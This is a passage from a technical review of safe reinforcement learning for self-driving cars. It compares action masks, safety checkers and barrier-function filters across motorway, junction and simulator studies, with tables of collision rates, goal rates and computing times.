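| Checker | On | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| Checker and penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 88.11% |
| Checker | Off | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| Checker and penalty | Off | 4.33% | 0.34% | 89.95% |

The policy came to depend on its checker when it was trained without the penalty, much as the policies of Krasowski and colleagues depended on their mask. When it was trained with the penalty, it drove about as well without the checker as the policy that had never had a checker.

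On these recordings, the checker made the car safer without making it less successful. In SUMO, where other cars react to the ego vehicle, the two protected policies again had no collisions but reached only 69 and 82 per cent of their goals, compared with 88 per cent for the unprotected policy.

An illegal cut-in can put the car inside the safe distance, which makes h negative. Wang's checker then normally requires the car to restore the safe distance within one 0.04-second step, which may be impossible. If no action meets all the conditions, the checker searches for the quickest recovery the car can manage while staying close to the policy's action. It also drops the requirement for a safe distance to the car behind and requires only that the two cars do not collide.

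Wang's paper describes the method as safe indefinitely if other road users obey the law. Two years later, Wang and Althoff wrote that it guarantees safety for only one time step, because its prediction does not account for cars changing lanes.

### Road edges and late braking

Barrier functions need a smooth measure of distance, but maps often store the edge of a road as a chain of straight segments, and the direction to the nearest point on such a chain can jump at a corner. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) avoids these jumps by turning the direction of measurement gradually along each segment. It covers the car with three circles, which extend beyond each side by a tenth of the car's width, and keeps every circle within the road.

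Which action is "nearest" also depends on how the engineer weights steering against braking. This filter weights the squared change in acceleration 30 times as heavily as the squared change in steering rate, so it steers away from the edge when it can and brakes only when necessary.

Xu and colleagues challenged the filter with a deliberately undertrained policy. Without the filter, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions with the road edge per 30-second run on four simulated maps. With the filter, it had none, and each step took less than 25 milliseconds. However, the simulated car was 16 centimetres long and there were no other vehicles on the road. It could also accelerate and brake at up to 40 metres per second squared, about five times what a real car can, which makes it much easier to correct a mistake in time. The researchers warn that a sudden narrowing of the road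 could leave the filter without a solution, especially if the car's controls are more limited.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains why a barrier function can trigger braking too late. Suppose the engineer sets h to the whole gap to a stopped car instead of the spare gap. An ego vehicle that travels at 20 metres per second and decides every 0.1 seconds covers 2 metres per step. With a β of 0.2, the checker lets the gap shrink by up to a fifth per step, so the vehicle can hold its speed until the gap is 10 metres. But at full braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the stopped car at about 15 metres per second.

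For a car following another in one lane, subtracting the safe distance solves this problem. Roundabouts and junctions have no simple formula, so Xu and colleagues predict a full stop instead. They assume that every vehicle brakes as hard as it can while steering along the centre of its lane, and they define h as the smallest clearance at any moment until all have stopped. If that clearance is 5 metres and β is 0.2, a vehicle may take any action after which a full stop would still leave at least 4 metres.

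This checker always has a solution because a vehicle that starts to brake now carries out the stop that the program has already predicted, so the smallest clearance does not shrink. A checker based on replacement could use the same prediction, but it would switch to full braking whenever an action failed the check, whereas projection changes the action only as much as necessary.

Xu and colleagues compared their policies with human drivers using recordings of 1,264 vehicles at a roundabout, covering 115 kilometres in total. In simulation, the protected policies had no collisions and shortened the median travel time by 14 per cent. The guarantee requires all vehicles to cooperate and to share their positions, speeds and routes without delay, which does not happen in ordinary traffic.

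### Checking a two-second plan

Wang and Althoff's checker deals with drivers who share nothing. Their policy outputs control inputs for the next two seconds at intervals of 0.04 seconds, and the checker looks for the safe plan closest to it:

minimise Σ ‖u_k − u_k,policy‖²

Here u_k is the control input at step k. The plan must respect the limits of the vehicle, stay clear of every area that set-based prediction assigns to another car, and end in an invariably safe set. The checker finds it in four steps:

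1. It predicts where the other cars could be during the next two seconds.
2. It computes the invariably safe set for the end of the plan.
3. It works out everywhere the ego vehicle could get to and removes the areas that others might occupy. This leaves one or more driving corridors, such as one past a slower car and one behind it.
4. It starts with the corridor closest to where the policy wanted to end up. There it finds the nearest safe plan for speed, and then one for steering.

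Most continuous action masks need a safe set without gaps. The checker avoids this requirement by handling each corridor separately, so it never has to average between left and right. Planning speed before steering also simplifies the calculation, because the grip available for turning depends on how hard the car is braking. But the checker can miss a safe plan this way, since a different speed might have made the steering possible.

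Wang and Althoff converted the highD recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each, in which the ego vehicle takes the place of a randomly chosen car. They first ran every scenario with random actions behind the checker:

| How the run ended | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Time ran out | 47.09% |
| Car reached its goal | 23.79% |
| No safe plan from the starting state | 17.61% |
| Collision attributed to another vehicle | 11.51% |

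The ego vehicle caused no collisions, even though its policy had learned nothing. The researchers then dropped the scenarios in which the checker could not find a safe speed plan at the start, which left 2,352 for training and testing. This made the task easier than driving on a real motorway, where a car can't skip the situations its checker can't solve.

During training, the protected policy never caused a collision or left the road. The unprotected policy did one or the other in almost every run for the first third of its training. The protected policy also converged much faster, although corrections do not always help a policy learn.

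Wang and Althoff also tested Wang's barrier functions with random actions and planning horizons from 0.04 to 4 seconds. The car caused a collision or left the road more often as the horizon grew. Their own checker had no such failures at any horizon they tested. The comparison is somewhat unfair to barrier functions, because Wang had designed them for a single step and the researchers had to extend them. But a planner needs a longer horizon, partly to allow for its computing time.

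The main practical weakness of their checker is its computing time. The planner is meant to produce a new plan every 400 milliseconds, but the checker took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor. Predicting other vehicles took 185 milliseconds of that, finding the corridors 111, optimising the plan 112 and computing the invariably safe set 43. Wang and Althoff say that they built the software in modules for quick prototyping, and that it would run faster if it used only the core C++ code without the Python interfaces.

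That is plausible, since the average has to fall by only about 15 per cent. But a car needs an answer on time in every cycle, and the prediction takes longer when more vehicles are nearby. A late answer is not dangerous in itself, because the car can continue with its last verified plan, which covers two seconds. Still, the published version was too slow to run in a car as designed.

### A checker on a real vehicle

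Li and colleagues ran their method, SOAR-Flow, on a real uncrewed ground vehicle. SOAR-Flow first trains a policy to imitate recorded driving, then improves it by reinforcement learning behind a checker. The policy proposes a point for the vehicle to drive towards, which in simulation lies up to 10 metres ahead and up to 3.7 metres to either side. The checker predicts the path the vehicle would take to that point under an ordinary controller. It accepts the point only if no barrier function shrinks by more than a set fraction per step along the path, and the path ends in a state where a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. Otherwise, it searches for a point that passes, such as one that leads round an obstacle.

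For the real vehicle, a human driver recorded 24 demonstrations of steering round obstacles. The vehicle then practised on two new layouts, one with an obstacle blocking a route the driver had used and one requiring a figure of eight round two obstacles. The final test was a bend with two obstacles. The table compares SOAR-Flow with three alternatives, including the checker's own controller driving without a learned policy. The success rates come from 20 runs per task, and the learned policies drove without correction.

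| Method | Steps corrected, blocked route | Success, blocked route | Success, figure of eight | Time, figure of eight | Success, new bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | – | 100% | 95% | 16.7 s | 85% |
| Imitation only | 4.31% | 85% | 65% | 18.2 s | 55% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (Gaussian-DSAC) | 2.46% | 95% | 90% | 16.0 s | 90% |
| SOAR-Flow | 0.68% | 100% | 100% | 15.4 s | 95% |

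Learning clearly improved on imitation, but its advantage over the engineers' controller was small. SOAR-Flow completed the figure of eight 8 per cent faster than the controller, with slightly more clearance. It also passed two more runs on the new bend, but that difference could easily be chance. In simulation, their average returns were almost equal, at 352 and 350, and the top speed was 10.75 metres per second (39 km/h). Li and colleagues do not report the real vehicle's speed.

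The checker did not prevent every violation. On the new bend, the controller hit the second obstacle in at least one run, even though it drove under the same barrier conditions. In simulation with the checker on, a variant trained on task reward alone accumulated a safety cost of 18.2 during training, compared with 0.18 for the full method. The safety proof assumes that the checker always finds a solution and that the vehicle moves as the model predicts.

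### Model, constraints and fallback

For a checker that corrects continuous controls, the engineer has to supply a model of how steering and acceleration move the car, but not a list of manoeuvres. Several of these projects use a single-track model, which treats the car as a bicycle with one wheel per axle. Rule-based checkers can use a cruder model, but they also need thresholds, and Chen and colleagues had to record a person's lane changes as well.

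The engineer must also write the safety constraints in a form that a computer can optimise quickly. Wang and Althoff replace the curved boundary of the invariably safe set with straight lines, which leaves out some safe states. Their method took about 2 milliseconds, while a general-purpose method took 186 milliseconds and left out slightly more safe states. With barrier functions, the engineer also has to choose the rate at which the margin may shrink. A low rate keeps the car further from danger but makes the constraints stricter and can leave the checker without a solution.

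Projection therefore needs a fallback just as replacement does. For a checker that plans ahead, this can be its last verified plan.

The model will never be exact, and Li and colleagues calculate how much its errors matter. Suppose the margin may shrink by a fraction β per step, and an error in the model can cost up to ε more at each step. The losses do not add up without limit, because the checker measures the margin again each time. In the long run, h can fall below zero by at most

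ε/β

If β is 0.2 and the error is at most 5 centimetres per step, the distance is 25 centimetres. An engineer who knows the size of the error can add this distance to the required clearance, provided that the checker still finds a solution at every step.

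## Which approach learns faster and drives better in direct tests?

A mask or checker changes what a policy experiences during training, which can make learning faster or slower.

### How interventions affect learning

In most simulators a crash ends the drive, so a policy without action masking or a safety checker spends much of its early training on short drives that end in similar crashes. A policy with either protection keeps driving and encounters more of the situations it must learn to handle. It also has fewer actions to try.

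A safety filter helps more when the task often leads the policy into danger. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes two tasks for a small simulated robot car. In the first, the car earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall, so pursuing reward kept bringing it near the wall. With a filter that simulated the outcome of each action before allowing it, the policy learned much faster and ended with a higher return than without one. In the second, the car drove to a goal past four pillars. The filter sped up learning less in this task because a clear route often existed, which left fewer crashes to prevent.

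Intervention can also hinder learning. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unprotected learner may understand its surroundings better because it has seen the results of unsafe actions. Projection also moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, so the policy gathers much experience there and little in the middle. Few safe actions may remain at the step after an action at the edge. For example, a car that always accelerates as hard as its checker permits keeps using up its spare gap to the car ahead.

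Adding the checker only after training can cause a different problem: the policy can keep pushing towards a limit while the checker keeps stopping it, which produces a jerky motion called chattering. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used PPO to teach a small drone to follow a path. A policy trained without the checker followed the path poorly once they switched the checker on. A policy trained with the checker and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and followed the path better.

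In the motorway study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, by contrast, adding a mask after training worked as well as training with it. The type of action probably explains the difference. When a mask rules out a manoeuvre from a short list, the policy can take its next-best choice, whereas the drone's filter altered continuous commands, and the policy had never learned to act with those corrections.

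### Which action should the learner remember?

Take the earlier example in which the policy chooses to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and projection makes the car brake at 1, the gentlest safe rate. The learner has to decide which of the two actions to credit with the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

| What the learner stores | What it can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
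| "Accelerate at 2" and the reward | What happens if it proposes this with the checker on | It has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals |
| "Accelerate at 2" and the reward minus a penalty | That unsafe proposals cost something | The engineer has to choose the penalty |
| "Brake at 1" and the reward | What braking at 1 really leads to | It learns nothing about the action it proposed |
| Both the penalised proposal and "brake at 1" | All of the above | One of the two records may not suit the algorithm |

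Storing the proposed action correctly describes how the car behaves with the checker, which turns a choice to accelerate into braking. If an engineer removes the checker, the same choice makes the car accelerate, with consequences that never occurred during the policy's training. This is one reason policies come to depend on their checkers.

Storing the executed action suits algorithms such as DQN and SAC, which can learn from any recorded experience. PPO, however, assumes that its data come from its current policy, which might almost never choose to brake at 1. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing the executed action only with algorithms like DQN and SAC. A mask on a fixed list of actions avoids the problem because the car always carries out the action the policy chose.

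Even with the right type of algorithm, projection removes information. Whether the policy proposes to accelerate at 2, 3 or 5, the car brakes at 1 and earns the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many algorithms for continuous control improve the policy with a critic, a network that estimates how good each action is. If the critic correctly gives all three proposals the same value, its estimates don't indicate how to change the policy. The policy may then never learn that braking at 3 would be even better.

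A penalty that grows with the correction restores the slope. A common choice is

penalty = w · (proposed action − executed action)²

With w at 0.1, the penalties for the three proposals are 0.9, 1.6 and 3.6 points, so the policy learns to move towards the safe range. Once inside it, the policy can compare different rates of braking by their actual rewards.

An engineer can also build the projection into the policy, so that the learner calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. In this example the effect is zero, since a proposal of 1.9 also ends in braking at 1. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. With suitable penalties, however, building it into the policy worked as well as or better than the other design on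 a range of tasks.

Unlike an ordinary safety penalty, a penalty on corrections need not change the best behaviour. A policy that would benefit from braking at 1 can propose that action itself and incur no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument but add that the size of the penalty still affects what a policy learns in practice. In Wang's motorway tests, for example, the penalised policy reached slightly fewer of its goals with the checker on.

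### A benchmark with a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to test masking, replacement and projection side by side. They used two non-driving tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a simulated drone (a quadrotor that moved only in a vertical plane) at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three methods used the same precomputed set of safe states, so differences in the results came from how each method intervened.

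The researchers trained five algorithms: DQN, SAC, PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, and TD3, an improved version of DDPG. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds. No protected learner violated the safety limits, while the unprotected ones still violated them after training converged.

On the drone, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection did much worse than replacement when the learner stored the proposed action without a penalty, as expected from action aliasing. Adding a constant penalty for each intervention gave the best results for both methods, and these exceeded the average of the unprotected learners. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for PPO. A random substitute is usually further than a projected action from what the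 policy would have chosen.

Krasowski and colleagues found that a failsafe controller combined with a penalty was simple to build and among the best performers. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable barrier function or planner, because small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution.

Masking may have done worse because the researchers used their early continuous mask, which worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone. Later masks by Stolz and colleagues clearly beat random replacement in a task with an obstacle.

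The ranking may not carry over to driving. In both tasks the balanced position is safe and earns the most reward, and there are no other moving objects. A car has to approach other vehicles to make progress, and its safe set changes as they move. A random safe action does little harm to a hovering drone, but on a motorway it could mean a needless lane change or hard braking.

### Steering masks in CARLA

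Delavari and colleagues compared ways of limiting a car's steering in one of CARLA's simulated towns. Their mask allows only steering values within 0.2 of the current one, on a scale where 1 is full lock. They also tried relative steering, in which the policy chooses a change of up to 0.2 in either direction, and a fixed list of five gentle steering values.

The table shows five versions, all trained with PPO. The target was 60 per cent of the highest average reward any version reached. The last column is the sum of the published success rates over 11 routes, each driven five times.

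| Steering | Range | Training steps to target | Routes completed, out of 55 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.02 million | 43 |
| Fixed list of five | −0.2 to 0.2 | 1.41 million | 35 |
| Relative | −1 to 1 | 1.66 million | 20 |
| No mask | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.88 million | 35 |
| Mask | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.75 million | 35 |

Delavari and colleagues expected the mask to speed up training, but the masked version trained the slowest of the five. Relative steering over the same range restricts the car in almost the same way, yet it reached the target 2.7 times as fast. With two throttle settings, it gives the policy 10 actions, while the masked version has 22 and blocks some of them at every step. The action encoding therefore seems to have mattered more than the restriction.

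The mask made driving steadier. On straight routes, the masked car was less than half as far from the centre of its lane as the unmasked car. It also completed all 20 drives on these routes, while the unmasked car completed 10. However, the unmasked car did better on routes with one turn. These comparisons include few independent trials, because the policy always took its most probable action and usually completed a route either every time or never.

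The comparison provides little evidence about safety. Delavari and colleagues reported no collision rates and left testing at different traffic levels to future work. Their reward also discouraged speeds above 25 km/h.

### Six learners on a slow highway

Yan and colleagues made a broader comparison on simulated highways in CARLA. Their combined method uses a reward machine, safe-distance tests and up to 11 DQNs. One network chooses among "faster", "idle", "slower" and "lane change". If its choice fails the safety check, the method replaces it with the choice of a network trained on only the other three actions, rather than with a fixed manoeuvre. The process repeats if the new choice also fails.

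Yan and colleagues compared an action-checking DQN with a plain DQN, a DQN constrained by a Lagrange multiplier, and a DQN that hands control to a rule-based driver when its own action is unsafe. The action-checking DQN tries its actions in order of estimated value and takes the first that passes, which is the same action it would choose if unsafe actions were masked. A second version adds what Yan and colleagues call mappings, which, among other things, treat a car straddling the lane line as present in both lanes.

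The table shows the share of drives without a collision on a two-lane highway. In the tests with forced cut-ins, a nearby car sometimes changed lanes regardless of the ego vehicle. The last column comes from a separate task in normal traffic, in which the ego vehicle had to take an exit.

| Method | Training, normal traffic | Test, normal traffic | Training, forced cut-ins | Test, forced cut-ins | Exits taken |
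|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 0% | 8.6% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 89.5% | 96.9% | 79.2% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Rule-based takeover | 91.4% | 89.1% | 46.9% | 78.1% | 0.1% |
| Action checking | 100% | 100% | 75.5% | 38.0% | 42.3% |
| Action checking with mappings | 99.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 87.5% | 50.2% |
| Combined method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 80.2% |

In normal two-lane traffic, simple action checking did as well as the method with 11 networks. Their final training returns were also almost equal, at 229 and 228, compared with 162 for the Lagrange multiplier and −165 for the plain DQN. The combined method's clearest advantage in normal traffic was at exits, where it left the highway about twice as often as simple action checking.

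With forced cut-ins, most of the improvement came from a better safety test. The mappings alone raised the collision-free share from 38 to 87.5 per cent, presumably because the car reacted before the other vehicle had fully entered its lane. The extra networks and the reward machine added about 5 points. When Yan and colleagues removed only the reward machine from the combined method, the share fell from 92.9 to 87.1 per cent. They also tested a learner with a reward machine but no action checking. It was safer than the plain DQN, but its safety still varied with traffic density.

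Speeds were low for a highway, with the ego vehicle limited to 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and other cars starting at 5 to 6. On a multi-lane road, the combined method averaged 7.34 metres per second without a collision in normal traffic. With forced cut-ins, it averaged 6.69 metres per second and collided in 13.4 per cent of runs. Yan and colleagues also measured how many steps each learner needed to reach 90 per cent of its own peak return, but they report the results only in a graph.

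It is puzzling that the combined method had no collisions while training with forced cut-ins but collided in 7.1 per cent of the two-lane tests, since the same check was active in both. The plain DQN crashed in every training drive, which makes it an unusually weak baseline. By comparison, the unmasked policies in the German motorway study caused collisions in only about 1 per cent of scenarios.

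The safety check also gives no hard guarantee, because it always marks at least one action as safe, and sometimes that action is only the least bad option. The check tests the distances to the cars ahead and behind in the ego vehicle's own lane and in the next lane, then looks up the permitted actions in a table. Even when all four distance tests fail, the table permits "idle", so the car holds its speed although it may already be too close to stop. A strict safety function would reject every action in that situation and trigger a fallback. This gap may account for some of the collisions, because a forced cut-in can suddenly make several tests fail.

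### Does a safety filter cost performance?

Engineers often assume that a safety filter limits how well a policy can eventually perform. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* contains a proof that this is not so for a perfect filter, which meets two conditions:

1. It always executes an action that allows the vehicle to stay safe forever.
2. If the policy's own action already does this, the filter leaves it unchanged.

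The theorem also requires every drive to start in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe. Rewards must be bounded, and the rewards, the filter and the probabilities of what happens next must not change over time.

To see why nothing is lost, write C(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a. The best achievable return V from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, C(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

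where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The first condition means that C(s, a) is always safe. The second means that the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as the maximum over all safe actions, and the best filtered policy earns as much as the best policy that never violates safety. It may still earn less than a policy that is free to take risks.

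The theorem shows that an algorithm guaranteed to converge without the filter also converges with it. This covers simple Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action, but the deep networks used for driving usually have no such guarantee. The theorem does not cover how fast training converges, which the researchers leave to future work.

A conservative driving checker fails the second condition because it rejects some safe actions that it cannot verify. The same reasoning then shows only that the policy can become the best among those the checker allows. In the example of the car behind the slow lorry, staying behind was worth 2 points and overtaking safely was worth 8. If the checker can never verify the lane change, training cannot raise the return above 2.

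The loss in performance therefore depends on how many useful actions the checker rejects. Wang's checker helped the car reach more of its goals in recorded motorway traffic. The mask tested in Aachen had to allow for much more uncertainty at junctions, and it made the car reach far fewer of its goals.

Other conditions are hard to meet on a road. Wang and Althoff had to drop scenarios in which their checker found no safe plan at the start, but such situations can't be excluded in real driving. Their checker also falls back on its last verified plan, so its response depends on earlier events unless the engineer includes that plan in the state.

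### What can be compared across studies

Collision rates from different studies often measure different things. Wang and Althoff leave out collisions they attribute to other vehicles, while Yan and colleagues count every collision. Wang and Althoff's rule would probably exclude many of the crashes after forced cut-ins. The 13.4 per cent in one study and the zero in the other therefore do not show which method is safer. The traffic also differs, because simulated cars often brake for the ego vehicle and recorded ones cannot.

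Learning times are also hard to compare. Delavari and colleagues set one target for all versions, but Yan and colleagues measure how quickly each learner reaches 90 per cent of its own peak. A policy that never drives well can reach that threshold quickly if its peak is low, and the plain DQN scored moderately to highly on this measure while crashing constantly. Counting training steps also leaves out computing time. The German motorway mask needed fewer steps than unmasked training but took far longer.

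Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, and some of their results recur in different settings. Learners with a mask or checker had far fewer crashes during training than learners without either on the pendulum, the drone, recorded motorway traffic and simulated highways. In several of these settings, penalising policies for being corrected made them less dependent on their checkers. SOAR-Flow achieved a similar effect by also teaching the policy to reproduce the corrections.

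It is still unclear whether masking unsafe actions or correcting them works better for cars. Krasowski and colleagues cite an adaptive cruise control study in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection, a form of correction. In Wang's motorway tests, agents reached more goals with projection than with masking, but the masked policy had only three actions available, which may explain its lower score.

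## At what speeds and on which roads have these methods been tested, and what limits them?

Few experiments with these methods combine high speed with complicated traffic. The table lists seven experiments, roughly from fastest to slowest. Its last column shows where the policy's information about other road users came from.

| Study | Method | Road | Speed | Other road users | Source of the state |
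|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, motorway | Mask | Recorded German motorways | Motorway speed | Recorded cars, which do not react | Recordings |
| Wang and Althoff | Checker | Recorded German motorways | Motorway speed | Recorded cars, which do not react | Recordings |
| Chen and colleagues | Checker | 400 m of two-lane road in CARLA | Up to 16.7 m/s | Two cars that follow a regret model | Simulator |
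| Krasowski and colleagues, town | Mask | Recorded junctions in Aachen | Town speed | Recorded cars, no pedestrians or cyclists | Recordings |
| Isele and colleagues | Mask | Junction without lights in SUMO | Up to 13.4 m/s | Cars that brake for the ego vehicle | Simulator |
| Yan and colleagues | Reward machine and checker | Highways in CARLA | Up to 10 m/s | Simulated cars, some with forced cut-ins | Simulator |
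| Huang and colleagues | Reward shaping | Small town in CARLA | 6.4 m/s on average | 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles | Simulator |

In the studies that use recorded traffic, the speeds tested largely depend on how fast that traffic was moving. On German motorways, lorries may drive at up to 80 km/h (22 metres per second), and the recommended speed for cars is 130 km/h (36 metres per second). The usual limit in German towns is 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second).

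Some "highway" tests were run at low speeds. In Chen and colleagues' test, the ego vehicle's target speed was 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h), and the two other cars began every drive from the same positions, at 5.6 metres per second. Yan and colleagues' highway test was even slower.

### Is speed the obstacle, or speed combined with traffic?

The fastest tests in the table have the simplest traffic, and the busiest test is the slowest, so the table alone does not show whether speed or traffic is harder to handle. The two mask studies by Krasowski and her co-authors, which both used set-based prediction and recorded traffic, allow a rough comparison. With the mask, the agent reached 8 or 22 per cent fewer goals on the motorway, depending on the type of network, and 43 to 62 per cent fewer at the three Aachen junctions, where traffic is much slower. The studies used different action lists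 and tests, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the large difference suggests that speed alone is not the main problem.

Motorways are easier because everyone drives in the same direction. The safe distance behind another car depends mostly on the difference between the two speeds, which is usually small. A car crossing at a junction has no speed in the ego vehicle's direction, so if it stops in the way, the ego vehicle needs its full stopping distance.

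Higher speed makes each of these conflicts harder to resolve. None of the seven tests includes a fast rural road, which combines motorway speeds with the conflicts of a junction because cars turn off, pull out and approach from the opposite direction at 25 metres per second or more.

### Stopping distance and the spread of other cars

Braking distance, v²/(2a), grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 7.2 times as far to stop from 36 metres per second as from 13.4. Braking at 8 metres per second squared also takes 4.5 seconds from the higher speed and 1.7 from the lower, so a program has to predict further ahead at high speed to show that the car can stop safely.

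During that time, the other cars' possible positions spread out. A car that can accelerate or brake at a rate a may end up as far as

½at²

ahead of or behind the place it would reach at constant speed. At 8 metres per second squared, this is 4 metres either way after one second, 16 after two, 36 after three and 64 after four.

The two effects have the same size if both cars have the same limit a. The ego vehicle takes v/a seconds to brake to a standstill, and in that time the other car's position spreads by

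½a(v/a)² = v²/(2a)

in each direction, which is exactly the ego vehicle's braking distance. At 13.4 metres per second, the ego vehicle needs 11 metres to stop, and the other car's position has become uncertain by 11 metres either way. At 36 metres per second, both figures are 81 metres. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples both the room the car needs and the room that others might occupy.

This calculation exaggerates the spread in ordinary traffic. Few cars can accelerate at 8 metres per second squared, a braking car does not reverse once it has stopped, and a law-abiding driver stays near the speed limit. But the spread is still large with these restrictions. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn at a junction and another car is approaching at the limit of 13.4 metres per second. Isele and colleagues found from human demonstrations that entering a junction from a standstill takes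 about five seconds. In that time the other car travels 67 metres if it holds its speed and 11 metres if it brakes fully. A program that relies only on the driver obeying the limit must treat the whole 56-metre stretch between those points as possibly occupied.

With several cars approaching, these stretches soon overlap and leave no gap that the program can verify, although a human driver would see several. Waiting may then be the only verified action, and the policy can learn little when it has no choice of action. These overlaps are probably why the Aachen masks were so much more restrictive than the motorway mask.

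Isele and colleagues avoided this by basing their margins on past prediction errors. The margins grow with the square of time, and the researchers aimed for six standard deviations. This leaves more gaps open than a limit based on full braking, but it doesn't provide a hard guarantee. They explicitly assume that other drivers follow a statistical distribution and do not act as adversaries.

### How computing time grows with traffic

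An exact safety test would have to consider everything that every driver might do. Isele and colleagues point out that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. If six vehicles, including the ego vehicle, each choose among four actions every 0.2 seconds, each step has 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A five-second turn has 25 steps, so there are 4,096²⁵, or about 10⁹⁰, possible sequences.

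A program can simplify this in two stages:

1. It assumes that each vehicle keeps to one manoeuvre for the whole five seconds. That leaves 4,096 combinations of 25 steps each, or about 100,000 steps to check.
2. It predicts only one manoeuvre for each vehicle. That leaves 6 × 25 = 150 positions.

Isele and colleagues used the second simplification for the other cars and tested three accelerations for the ego vehicle. This makes the calculation fast, but the predicted drivers can respond to one another only within their safety margins. In dense traffic, where one driver slows to let another in, which gaps exist depends on those responses.

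Set-based prediction avoids listing sequences by computing one region for each vehicle that covers them all. Pek and Althoff approximate the invariably safe set in time that grows linearly with the number of road users. Even so, Wang and Althoff's complete checker took 473 milliseconds on average. In that time, a car covers about 6 metres at 13.4 metres per second and about 17 metres at 36 metres per second.

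Computing the exact set of safe states in advance is practical only when few quantities describe the state, because the standard method divides each quantity into steps and works through the resulting grid. In *Safety with Agency*, a study of driver assistance in a racing simulator, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) put the practical maximum at about six continuous quantities. Each car needs four (two position coordinates, heading and speed), so two cars need eight. With 100 steps per quantity, going from six quantities to eight increases the grid from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ states.

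A neural network can approximate the safe set for many more quantities, but the approximation can be wrong. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained such networks for one car, described by eight quantities, on an oval track. They added training examples in which the car only just stays on the track. With a prediction horizon of 4.5 seconds, this reduced the failure rate in simulation from 35 to 16 per cent. With a horizon of 6 seconds and the same amount of training, it reduced the rate only from 47 to 36 per cent. Training some networks for longer reduced failures to 8 per cent. A fast car needs the longer horizons, which were the hardest to learn. The track also had no other traffic.

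### Why a method has to be rebuilt for each kind of road

Li and colleagues' survey of motion planning found that most studies train a policy for one driving task. A car-following policy may need only the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and their relative speed, and may output only an acceleration. Lane keeping mostly needs the distance from the lane centre as input and steering as output. Turning at a junction needs information about crossing traffic, which neither policy receives. Lane changing became a standard task early on. Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), for example, studied it in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*.

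Masks and checkers add more parts that suit only one kind of road. The junction mask of Isele and colleagues tests three accelerations from a standstill, which would be useless on a motorway. When Krasowski and colleagues adapted their method from motorways to towns, they needed a new list of actions, a second safety test and a new emergency manoeuvre, and still had to leave out one junction. Roundabouts, level crossings and lanes shared with trams would each need further rules.

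*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) raises the same concern about an earlier provably safe method, which worked in a simple driving scenario, but it was unclear how it would scale to more complex ones. The paper also considers verifying a policy after training instead of restricting its actions. If verification finds a fault, engineers have to restart training, and more faults are possible on roads with more kinds of situations.

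Even small changes in a road can affect how well a learned policy drives. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drift, which means sliding through a bend with the rear tyres at the limit of their grip. On the training track, the car was typically 0.13 metres from its intended path. On three other tracks, which differed only in how their bends tightened, it was typically 0.26 to 0.39 metres away. The car still followed the path more closely than a conventional planner, which had an error of 0.37 to 0.53 metres on the same tracks.

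### Limited sight and late information

The faster the traffic, the further away a car has to detect other vehicles. Isele and colleagues chose a sensing range of 100 metres for a road with a limit of 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second). At that speed, an approaching car covers about 55 metres in the five seconds that the ego vehicle needs to enter the junction. They raised this to 75 metres to allow for drivers slightly above the limit, then added 25 metres to give the car time to detect and track each vehicle. The resulting range was well within the 200-metre maximum of the laser scanners (lidar) on their real car.

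By the same reasoning, the distance the ego vehicle must see soon reaches the sensor's limit on a faster road. A car approaching at 36 metres per second covers 180 metres in five seconds. With the extra 25 metres, the ego vehicle would have to see 205 metres, even if no car exceeded that speed. Overtaking on a rural road requires a much longer view. If the ego vehicle spends eight seconds in the opposite lane at 25 metres per second, and an oncoming car travels at the same speed, each covers 200 metres, so the road must be clear for at least 400 metres.

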